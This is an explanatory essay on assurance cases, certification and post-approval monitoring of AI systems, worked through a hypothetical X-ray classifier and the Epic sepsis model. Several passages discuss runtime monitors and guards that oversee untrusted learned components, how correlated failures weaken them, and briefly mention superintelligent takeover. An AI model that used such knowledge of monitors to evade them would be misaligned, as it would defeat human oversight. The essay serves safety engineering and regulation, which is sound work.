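An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a general version: the system will do what it is meant to do and create no "unacceptable risks" from introduction to retirement, as long as people use it within its defined scope. The provider breaks this claim into smaller ones until it has direct evidence for each, such as a test result or a hospital's records.

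In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue that each step should be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. "The classifier missed 10% of collapsed lungs in our test, so it will miss about 10% in your hospital" is not deductive, because the hospital's patients may differ from those in the test. The provider has to add a claim that the test films represent the hospital's patients and find evidence for it. This takes more work, but it lets an assessor see the assumption and challenge it.

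Somebody then has to look for reasons the argument could be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that an explicit argument helps developers and outsiders to spot shortcomings in a risk assessment, but it helps only if they are willing to find them. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger. An official review found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

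*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular cases, so that a manufacturer can build on its suppliers' cases instead of writing the whole case itself. For the X-ray classifier, the company that makes the hospital's reading-list software could supply the part of the case about how films move up the list.

### A short case for the X-ray classifier

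Suppose 300 hospitals use the classifier only to reorder the reading list, and all have switched on the one-hour rule for unread films. The provider claims that films left unread overnight will lead to at most three cases of serious harm a year in total. It bases this on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses at most 120 of every 1,000 collapsed lungs | 75 misses in a test on 750 | The hospitals see more patients lying flat than the test did |
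| At most a quarter of the patients arrive at night | Hospital records | The records come from hospitals without a trauma unit |
| The one-hour rule works at least 19 times out of 20 | Logs from a trial | It fails more often on busy nights |
| At most one in 50 patients whose film waits overnight comes to serious harm | Doctors' estimate | The patients whom the classifier misses are sicker than average |

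The hospitals see 60,000 patients with collapsed lungs a year, so the classifier misses at most 7,200, of whom at most 1,800 arrive at night. The one-hour rule fails for at most 90 of those 1,800. If one in 50 of the 90 is seriously harmed, that is 1.8 cases a year, which is within the limit.

However, the calculation assumes that each rate applies to the patients left over from the step before. The one-in-50 figure is the least reliable on this count. It is close to a guess, and it describes patients in general, while eight of every 20 patients the classifier misses are lying flat and are often the sickest. If one in ten of these patients came to serious harm, and one in 50 of the others, the average would be about one in 19. The total would then be 4.7 patients seriously harmed a year, and the case would fail.

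The provider could look for better evidence in the records of patients whose images showed a collapsed lung but went unread overnight. To support the one-in-50 figure with 95% confidence, it would need at least 149 such patients, none of whom suffered serious harm. These patients would also have to resemble those whom the classifier misses.

Small doubts also add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion without knowing how the doubts are related, the assessor would have to be almost 99% sure of each claim.

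### Designs that ask less of the learned part

The provider can repair this case without improving the classifier. The technician who takes an X-ray records the patient's position, so a simple rule could send every film of a patient lying flat directly to a radiologist. The other patients account for 12 misses a year in each hospital, leading to about 0.9 cases of serious harm a year across all 300 hospitals. If 1,500 of a hospital's 10,000 films show patients lying flat, its radiologists would have to read about four films a day ahead of the queue.

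Another option is a monitor, a separate program that checks the classifier's work. Suppose the hospital that wants to send patients home buys a much better classifier, which misses one collapsed lung in 1,000, and adds a monitor that reads every film the classifier doesn't flag. In tests on all kinds of collapsed lungs, the monitor found 99% of them. If it does equally well on the ones the classifier missed, the two programs together miss one in 100,000.

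Now suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 collapsed lungs are hard to see. The classifier misses 90 of these and 10 of the other 99,000, so it still misses one in 1,000 overall. The monitor misses half of the hard ones and about 0.5% of the others, so it still finds 99% overall. Together they now miss about 45 of the 100,000, or one in 2,200, which is 45 times as many as before, even though each program's test scores are the same.

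The provider could test the monitor only on films that the classifier missed. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches 99% of them, the provider would need 299 such films, and the monitor would have to catch every one. Collecting them would mean running the classifier on about 299,000 films of collapsed lungs, but testing the two programs together for a miss rate of one in 100,000 would also take about 300,000. The monitor therefore saves no testing unless the provider has another reason to think the two programs make unrelated mistakes.

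Different sensors may provide such a reason. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that detects objects separately by camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). They multiply the failure rates only if the failures are independent, but thick fog can degrade both a camera and lidar. The one-hour rule is more plausibly independent of the classifier, since a timer doesn't use the film and so isn't affected by how difficult it is to read. Both could still fail together after a motorway pile-up, when many patients arrive lying flat and the radiologists fall behind.

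Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want engineers to pursue "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They would treat the learned parts of a self-driving car as untrusted black boxes and have a guard check them while the car is running. The guard can often be conventional software, which engineers can assure because they know exactly how it works. The assessor then needs most of the evidence to be about the guard and can accept weaker evidence about the learned parts.

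A guard also needs a safe response when it finds a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. The backup's task is easier to specify and verify than driving across a city. But a backup that takes over too readily also creates risks. If a fleet drives a million miles a week and its monitor raises a false alarm every 10,000 miles, the cars will make 100 needless emergency stops a week, some of them in front of other traffic.

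Bloomfield and Rushby want governments to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk applications. A stricter policy would allow learned components only where a conventional system can override them. This would work well for a network that suggests settings for a chemical plant, because conventional software can reject any setting outside fixed limits. It would work less well for perception, because the overriding system may itself need AI, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. No conventional program can reliably determine whether a radiologist would see a collapsed lung or whether a shape ahead is a pedestrian. Applied literally, the policy would rule out driverless taxis, including Waymo's, which cause far fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

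Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking large language models will usually involve more AI. They ask that the AI checkers be different from the system being monitored and demonstrably more reliable. The numbers above suggest that this is hard to demonstrate, especially if both models learned from much the same text.

### Certify now, or require a guarantee

People who want to certify AI systems now, based on risk assessment and testing, can point out that no earlier technology came with a full guarantee. Regulators approved jets whose software nobody had proved correct, and the jets became very safe. Refusing AI systems until someone can prove them correct would deprive people of useful products.

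Dalrymple and colleagues draw a different lesson from the history of engineering. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. People built bridges without a guarantee, but many fell down before engineers understood why. Society can learn from such failures when each does limited damage, but Dalrymple and colleagues are most concerned about AI systems whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe that leaves no chance to learn from it.

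For such systems, they want the developer to provide a quantitative guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. They grade verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for a person to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and they consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough.

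Max Tegmark, a physicist and one of their co-authors, would make this a legal requirement. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he argues that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. The comparison supports requiring numbers, but not necessarily proofs, because drug companies get their numbers from trials on samples of patients.

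The main objection is that nobody has the specifications and world models these proofs would need. In one of the paper's examples, a medical diagnosis system, the specification includes diagnosing diseases precisely from a patient's symptoms, and the world model has to describe the human body and the environmental causes of disease. Medicine has no such model. A proof based on a rough substitute would be valid for the substitute but wouldn't rule out a fatal error with a real patient.

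Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system stays safe for n steps. The real system then stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This formula shows how good the model has to be. If ε is one in 10,000 and a household robot takes one step a second, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 37% in less than three hours. The actual probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

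They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing the model down, as an assurance case also requires, but it doesn't make the model accurate. They further argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models are possible. This applies only to dangers that come from competence, not to cases such as a car killing someone because it misinterprets the road.

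The proposal is more convincing for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A developer can specify the synthesiser's limits with a list of forbidden sequences. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that would judge whether any new sequence could be harmful, which would require a model of how molecules cause disease. The objection about missing models applies to this broader system but not to the list.

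In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as part of a mix of approaches, but criticises many papers for claiming too much. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a mix, including cheap tests, because nobody knows how soon very dangerous systems will arrive. The disagreement is therefore more about whether the law should require proofs before anyone knows how to produce them than about whether proofs are useful. Requiring them now for the most dangerous systems would in effect ban those systems. Some supporters of such a requirement would accept that, but they should defend the requirement as a ban.

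### What machine-checked proofs change

AI has made proofs much easier to obtain. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by giving a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American reports that the proof was checked in Lean, a programming language that verifies every step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists solutions to other long-standing problems, such as whether non-sofic groups exist.

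This progress answers the old objection that the proofs needed for guarantees take experts too long to write. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes a company that now spends months testing the programs it supplies for new computer chips. If AI wrote each program and proved it correct in one pass, the work would take hours. De Moura, who created Lean, names specification as a long-standing bottleneck, along with verification and testing.

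Even when proofs are easy to produce, they still need a specification. Mathematicians had already agreed on what it would mean to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, so Lean only had to check that the proof reached that conclusion. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order, but forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* similarly warns against assuming that formally verified work from an AI can't be sloppy. The X-ray classifier doesn't have even a faulty specification that someone could correct.

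Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits as well as practical ones. Part of the argument is that even simplified versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone is not decisive, because checking neural networks is also NP-complete, and the best tool still settled 94% of the problems in the 2026 competition. But while faster tools can help with hard proofs, they don't help when nobody has managed to state the requirement to be proved.

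The experience of ARIA, a British government research agency, supports the same conclusion. It funds Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to show that AI could work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped plans to fund specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that £18 million moved to mathematical tools instead.

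Ammann, who now directs the programme, expects that as proofs become more common, trust will depend increasingly on their specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. A buyer also needs a reason to believe that a proof applies to the system it is buying. Ammann thinks a timely international agreement to let powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper" is less likely now than when the programme began.

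For now, easily produced proofs may help conventional safeguards more than learned systems. A developer can specify precisely that an unread film must move to the top of the list after 60 minutes, and an AI could write the timer along with a proof that it meets this specification. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. An assessor could reasonably start to expect such proofs for guards and backups, even where nobody can provide one for the network these safeguards protect.

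The same progress weakens one argument against preparing for extreme risks. In October 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby dismissed takeover by a superintelligent AI as a remote threat because they thought current technology was far from real intelligence. That view is harder to maintain after a year in which AI solved famous open problems. But they accepted that an existential threat would require "massive assurance" even if its probability were low, and they argued that protection against it would have to come from outside the system.

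### When a certificate does harm

Some critics think certificates can make matters worse. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, calls certification of frontier models "an ineffective and dangerous policy route". It argues that the risks typically emerge when people use a model, so approving the model alone cannot cover them. It also predicts that certificates will help companies keep their products secret and leave them little incentive to worry about safety.

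A certificate could also change how people behave. Suppose radiologists catch 95% of the 20 collapsed lungs that the classifier misses each year, so only one goes undetected. If certification made them less careful and they caught only 85%, three would go undetected. That would triple the number of patients harmed by the classifier's mistakes, even though the classifier itself had not changed.

The public seems to value certificates. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, a study by Thinks Strategy and Insight for the British government, found that participants responded well to certification but did not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. But many wanted to see other people use self-driving cars before trying one, even if they knew that someone had checked the cars.

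Wrongly granted certificates may also be more common than a "95% confidence" label suggests. Suppose a test passes 80% of good products and 5% of bad ones. If 30% of the products submitted are bad, about 2.6% of the certificates go to bad products. If 90% are bad, perhaps because the technology is new and the certificate is profitable, the share rises to 36%. A certifier should therefore track how many applicants fail and how many approved products later turn out to be bad.

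*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, recommends minimising wrongly granted certificates through effective governance, including ways for people to complain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) adds that assessing risks doesn't by itself ensure that anyone avoids them, and calls for independent auditing and oversight bodies. These measures cost money, but a certification scheme that lacks them deserves much of its critics' distrust.

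Withholding a certificate keeps a product off the market only if the law forbids uncertified sales. Where such sales are legal, hospitals would still buy X-ray software, but they would have only the seller's word for how well it works. The critics' argument is strongest against a general statement that a model is "safe", and much weaker against a certificate that specifies one use, the measured miss rate and the groups for which the evidence is poor.

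### The cost of waiting

Delay can also kill people. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety regulator, noted that 35,200 people had died on the country's roads the year before, and asked how many lives might be lost while waiting for perfect self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's answer in a 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*.

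Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* summarises a comparison of 500 scenarios for introducing driverless cars. Allowing the cars into wide use when they are 10% safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. The earlier introduction saved more lives in nearly all the short-term scenarios and in all the long-term ones.

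This result relies partly on an assumption, stated in RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, that the cars will improve faster the sooner they are on the road. That is plausible, since engineers can study the situations the cars encounter. But they might learn nearly as much from a few thousand cars as from a few million. In that case, a regulator could allow a limited release first and keep much of the benefit with less of the risk.

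The regulator also has to know that the cars are 10% safer. RAND earlier estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement in the death rate would take five billion miles of driving. By the same method, a 10% improvement would take about 22 billion miles, some 80 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by the middle of 2026. It is therefore harder to check that a car has met a more permissive threshold. A large improvement, such as Waymo's in injuries, can be demonstrated in far fewer miles.

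A mistake about how safe driverless cars are could cancel the benefit of allowing them. If they did half of all driving and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 1,760 of the 35,200 deaths a year. If they were 10% more dangerous, they would cause about 1,760 additional deaths. A regulator who couldn't tell which was true would have no reason to expect a benefit, apart from what engineers might learn.

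The totals also don't show who dies. If deaths fell from 100 to 90, but 30 of the 90 were people whom a human driver would not have hit, many people would object. Someone who counts only lives would still allow the cars, but someone who thinks a regulator has a special duty not to approve a product that kills might ask for a larger reduction in deaths, and data from more miles of driving would not settle their disagreement.

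The harm from delaying approval of the X-ray classifier depends on what hospitals do without it. About 50 patients a year arrive at the example hospital at night with a collapsed lung. If nobody there reads films at night, and one in 50 of these patients comes to serious harm, that is one case a year. With the classifier, night staff could read the flagged films, so only five of these patients would be left waiting and the harm would fall to one case in ten years. Across 300 such hospitals, a year's delay would lead to about 270 additional cases of serious harm. But if staff already read every film promptly and would stop once they had the classifier, approving it without the one-hour rule would cause 30 cases a year across the same number of hospitals.

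### Three decisions about one classifier

A hospital with no night reading has a strong case for getting the classifier soon. An assessor could approve it for reordering the list, on condition that films of patients lying flat go straight to whoever is on duty and that a radiologist reads everything else in the morning. The one-in-50 guess matters less here, because the harm with the classifier and the harm without it are both proportional to that figure. If the true figure were one in ten, the classifier would prevent five times as much harm.

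Without the one-hour rule, the classifier could leave patients worse off than before at hospitals where staff already read every film promptly. The assessor should therefore approve it at these hospitals only if they have switched the rule on and tested it on busy nights. The software can enforce the first condition by not reordering the list when the timer is off.

The assessor should refuse certification for the hospital that wants to send patients home without anyone reading their films. The hospital needs a miss rate of at most 1%, but the classifier misses 10% of collapsed lungs. About 20 patients a year would leave with an undetected collapsed lung, and no one would review their films later. A monitor with a 99% test score would not change this decision unless the provider could show that the monitor finds the collapsed lungs the classifier misses.

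## Keeping a certificate valid after approval

An assessor approves one version of the X-ray classifier, tested on certain films, for hospitals that work in a certain way. Hamon and colleagues raised the possibility of an expiry date because AI models often keep taking in new data, and after a few updates they may behave very differently from when they entered service.

A certificate can stop being true even if the model isn't retrained. The data in use can become different from the test data, for example when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts treating more trauma patients. Engineers call this distribution shift, or drift if it happens gradually. The way people use the model can also change, for example when night staff stop reading the films that the classifier doesn't flag.

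An expiry date eventually forces a reassessment of all of these, but that can take years. Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray machine one year into a five-year certificate, and the classifier's detection rate falls from 90% to 75%. The classifier would miss 30 more collapsed lungs a year, or 120 before the certificate expired. A one-year certificate would reduce the number of missed cases, but providers whose products and customers hadn't changed would have to repeat their tests every year.

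### A sepsis model outside its maker's tests

Sepsis is a severe, often fatal reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital software, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

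Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, and about 12% of those alerts were correct. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so the alerts could have sped up treatment for only 7% of the patients with sepsis.

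Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and counted the onset as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on such data by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect have sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

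The study shows that a model can be less accurate in a new hospital than reported, and that hundreds of hospitals can use a product before anyone outside the company tests it properly. It doesn't show that the model got worse over time, since it may have performed just as poorly on its first day in Michigan.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. (These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases.)

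Even the better model needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss most of its cases.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health organisations were still using the old version. A product can stay in use after a journal publishes a bad result about it. If the product had had an expiring certificate, somebody would have had to defend the product to keep it in use.

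### How many cases it takes to notice

Monitoring means comparing a system's outputs with what later turns out to be true. Suppose a certificate allows an error rate of 1%. The provider wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate rises to 2%, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

In n cases with a true error rate p₀, the number of errors averages np₀, with a standard deviation of √(np₀(1 − p₀)). The provider sets the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above that average, a level that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the average at the higher rate p₁ has to lie another 0.84 of its own standard deviations above the alarm. Solving for n gives:

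n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, n is (0.164 + 0.118)² / 0.01², or roughly 800. The provider would expect 8 errors in 800 cases at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13. The table applies the formula to missed collapsed lungs in the example hospital, which sees 200 collapsed lungs a year.

| Rise in miss rate | Collapsed lungs needed | Time in one hospital |
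|---|---|---|
| 10% to 25% | 33 | 2 months |
| 1% to 2% | 800 | 4 years |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 40 years |

A hospital can therefore notice quickly when a mediocre classifier becomes a bad one, but it might take years to notice that a very good classifier has become twice as dangerous.

If 300 such hospitals pool their results, they collect 800 cases in five days. But pooling can hide a local fault. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 25% at one of the 300, the pooled rate rises only to 10.05%, and detecting that would take about 37 years. The provider should therefore also test each hospital separately. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would get about 15 false alarms in every round. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would solve this, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would then take about 1,800 cases instead of 800.

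### When outcomes arrive late or never

These calculations count only cases whose outcome is known. When a radiologist reads every film by morning, a miss is usually discovered within a day. But if a group of hospitals handles 800 cases a month and learns the outcomes six months later, it would need seven months to notice the rise from 1% to 2%. By then it would have handled 5,600 cases, with about 56 more errors than at the old rate.

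The hospital that wants to send patients home would learn of a missed collapsed lung only if the patient came back. If half of such patients came back, a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2% would look like a rise from 0.5% to 1%, and the hospital would need about 1,600 cases to notice it. If a new clinic opened nearby and the share coming back fell to a quarter while the true miss rate doubled, the recorded rate would stay at 0.5%.

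Some outcomes are never observed. A bank cannot find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid their loans unless it lends to a random few of them anyway. A successful warning can also look like a mistake. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert appears in the records as a false alarm.

Providers can also monitor inputs and outputs without knowing outcomes, but they have to choose what to monitor. With the new X-ray machine, the classifier flags 640 of 10,000 films instead of 670. Detecting such a small drop would take about 42,000 films, or more than four years. A program that reads the machine's name from the image file could alert the provider at the first film.

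### Which changes require a new assessment

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Like Article 15, it doesn't set an error rate at which the provider has to act.

A system also needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* counts a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change of intended purpose. However, under the European Commission's *Article 43*, in a text that does not yet include the 2026 amendments, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

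These rules cover changes to the system and its purpose, but not changes in the world. If a hospital starts receiving more trauma patients, the classifier itself has not changed, so only monitoring or the certificate's expiry would prompt a reassessment.

Updating one AI system can also cause problems in another that hasn't changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards. The monitoring system is slower to raise an alarm for patients whom the first system rates as low-risk. The first system's provider then retrains it on newer data, as its approved plan allows, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the scores no longer mean what they did when the monitoring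 system was tested, so that system may perform worse.

Each system could keep its certificate even if the combination became less safe. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But the provider of the monitoring system can't analyse the effect of an update until it learns of it.

CERRE also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. Listing many future changes makes that assessment harder but can avoid later assessments. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment.

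### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, a company must generally return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve specific changes along with the original device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The FDA's August 2025 version keeps these three parts.

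The maker of the X-ray classifier could plan to retrain it on more films of patients lying flat and to add machines from a fourth manufacturer. The protocol might require a test on 750 new films of collapsed lungs from the old machines and another 750 from the new ones, with at most 75 misses in each set and no more than 60 false alarms per 1,000 other films. If the retrained version missed 60 on the old machines and 70 on the new ones and met the false-alarm limit, the company could release it without a new application, but should update the instructions and tell the hospitals. If it missed 80 on the new machines, the company could not add those machines under the plan.

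Planned changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the same plan could not allow the company to tell hospitals that they may send patients home without anyone reading their unflagged films, even though this would not require changing the model's weights. The FDA gives a similar example of software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Under the plan, its maker may retrain the software to find more of them and extend it to other X-ray machines. If the maker also trains it to detect collapsed lungs, the maker must submit a new application, even if the new function is just as accurate.

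A plan also has to prevent small losses from adding up. Suppose it allows each update to lower the detection rate by up to two percentage points. If the company compares each version with the one before, five updates could lower the rate from 90% to 80%. If it always compares with the original, as in another of the FDA's examples, the rate cannot fall below 88%.

The company runs these tests and judges the results itself, and the FDA does not intend to review a change again if it followed the plan. The FDA can seize products if a company departs from its plan, but only if it learns of the departure. The guidance therefore also covers what happens after an update, including how the company will spot worse performance in particular groups of patients, how it will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events, and whether it can return devices to the previous version.

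### Assurance cases that evidence can overturn

A certificate is either valid or not, but the argument behind it may fail in only one place. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes "continuous assurance cases", in which evidence gathered while the system is in use can strengthen, challenge or invalidate each claim. The developer links every claim to its evidence and the assumptions behind that evidence. When something changes, the developer can see which claims to check again, and may not have to repeat the whole assessment.

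The assurance case for the X-ray classifier included the claims that the one-hour rule for unread films works at least 19 times out of 20 and that the 300 hospitals would see at most three cases of serious harm a year. Suppose the hospitals find from their logs that the rule works only 17 times out of 20. It would then fail for 270 of the 1,800 patients whom the classifier misses at night, instead of 90, and the estimate of serious harm would rise from 1.8 cases a year to 5.4. That is above the limit of three, so the assurance case would no longer hold, even though the classifier is as accurate as before. Engineers would have to repair the timer, but they could keep the test results for the network.

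Evidence from use can also strengthen a claim. If the hospitals recorded 6,000 misses among 60,000 collapsed lungs in a year, they would know the average miss rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point, far more precisely than the original test on 750 allowed.

Zheng and colleagues present this as a research agenda and say that engineers still need principled rules for how new evidence should change a case. One sensible rule would be to decide before release which results suspend the certificate, so that a provider can't explain away each bad result as it arrives. The certificate should also lapse if the provider stops collecting outcomes, because an absence of reported errors would then be no evidence that the system works correctly.

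### Learning from harm

Monitoring counts errors only after they have happened. By the time the 13th error triggers an alarm, 13 patients may have been injured. Testing before release avoids this, so a regulator should not accept a promise of monitoring in place of a test that the provider could have done beforehand.

Supporters of monitoring reply that releasing a product in stages, as Utah did with its acne pilot, limits the harm. Suppose an update raises the classifier's miss rate from 10% to 25%, and hospitals learn of each miss after 30 days. If all 300 hospitals install the update at once, they soon have the 33 cases they need to detect the change, but the classifier misses about 745 more collapsed lungs before the outcomes arrive. If only ten hospitals install it, detecting the change takes six days longer, but the classifier misses only about 30 more.

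The reply is weaker if the first hospitals differ from the rest. The new sepsis model scored 0.92 in one health system and 0.82 in another, so releasing it first where it scored 0.92 would have overstated how well it performed in the other. Ten hospitals would see only about 100 collapsed lungs a year in patients lying flat, so a problem in a smaller group could go unnoticed. A small first release also offers little protection if a single failure could be catastrophic.

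A provider can reduce the harm further by running a new version silently, scoring real patients without showing staff the results. In the four health systems that tested both sepsis models, the old version ran this way while the new one raised the alerts. A silent trial of the updated X-ray classifier could reveal its higher miss rate without delaying anyone's treatment. The trial could not show whether radiologists would become less careful once they relied on the new version, so the provider would still need to release it to a few hospitals first.
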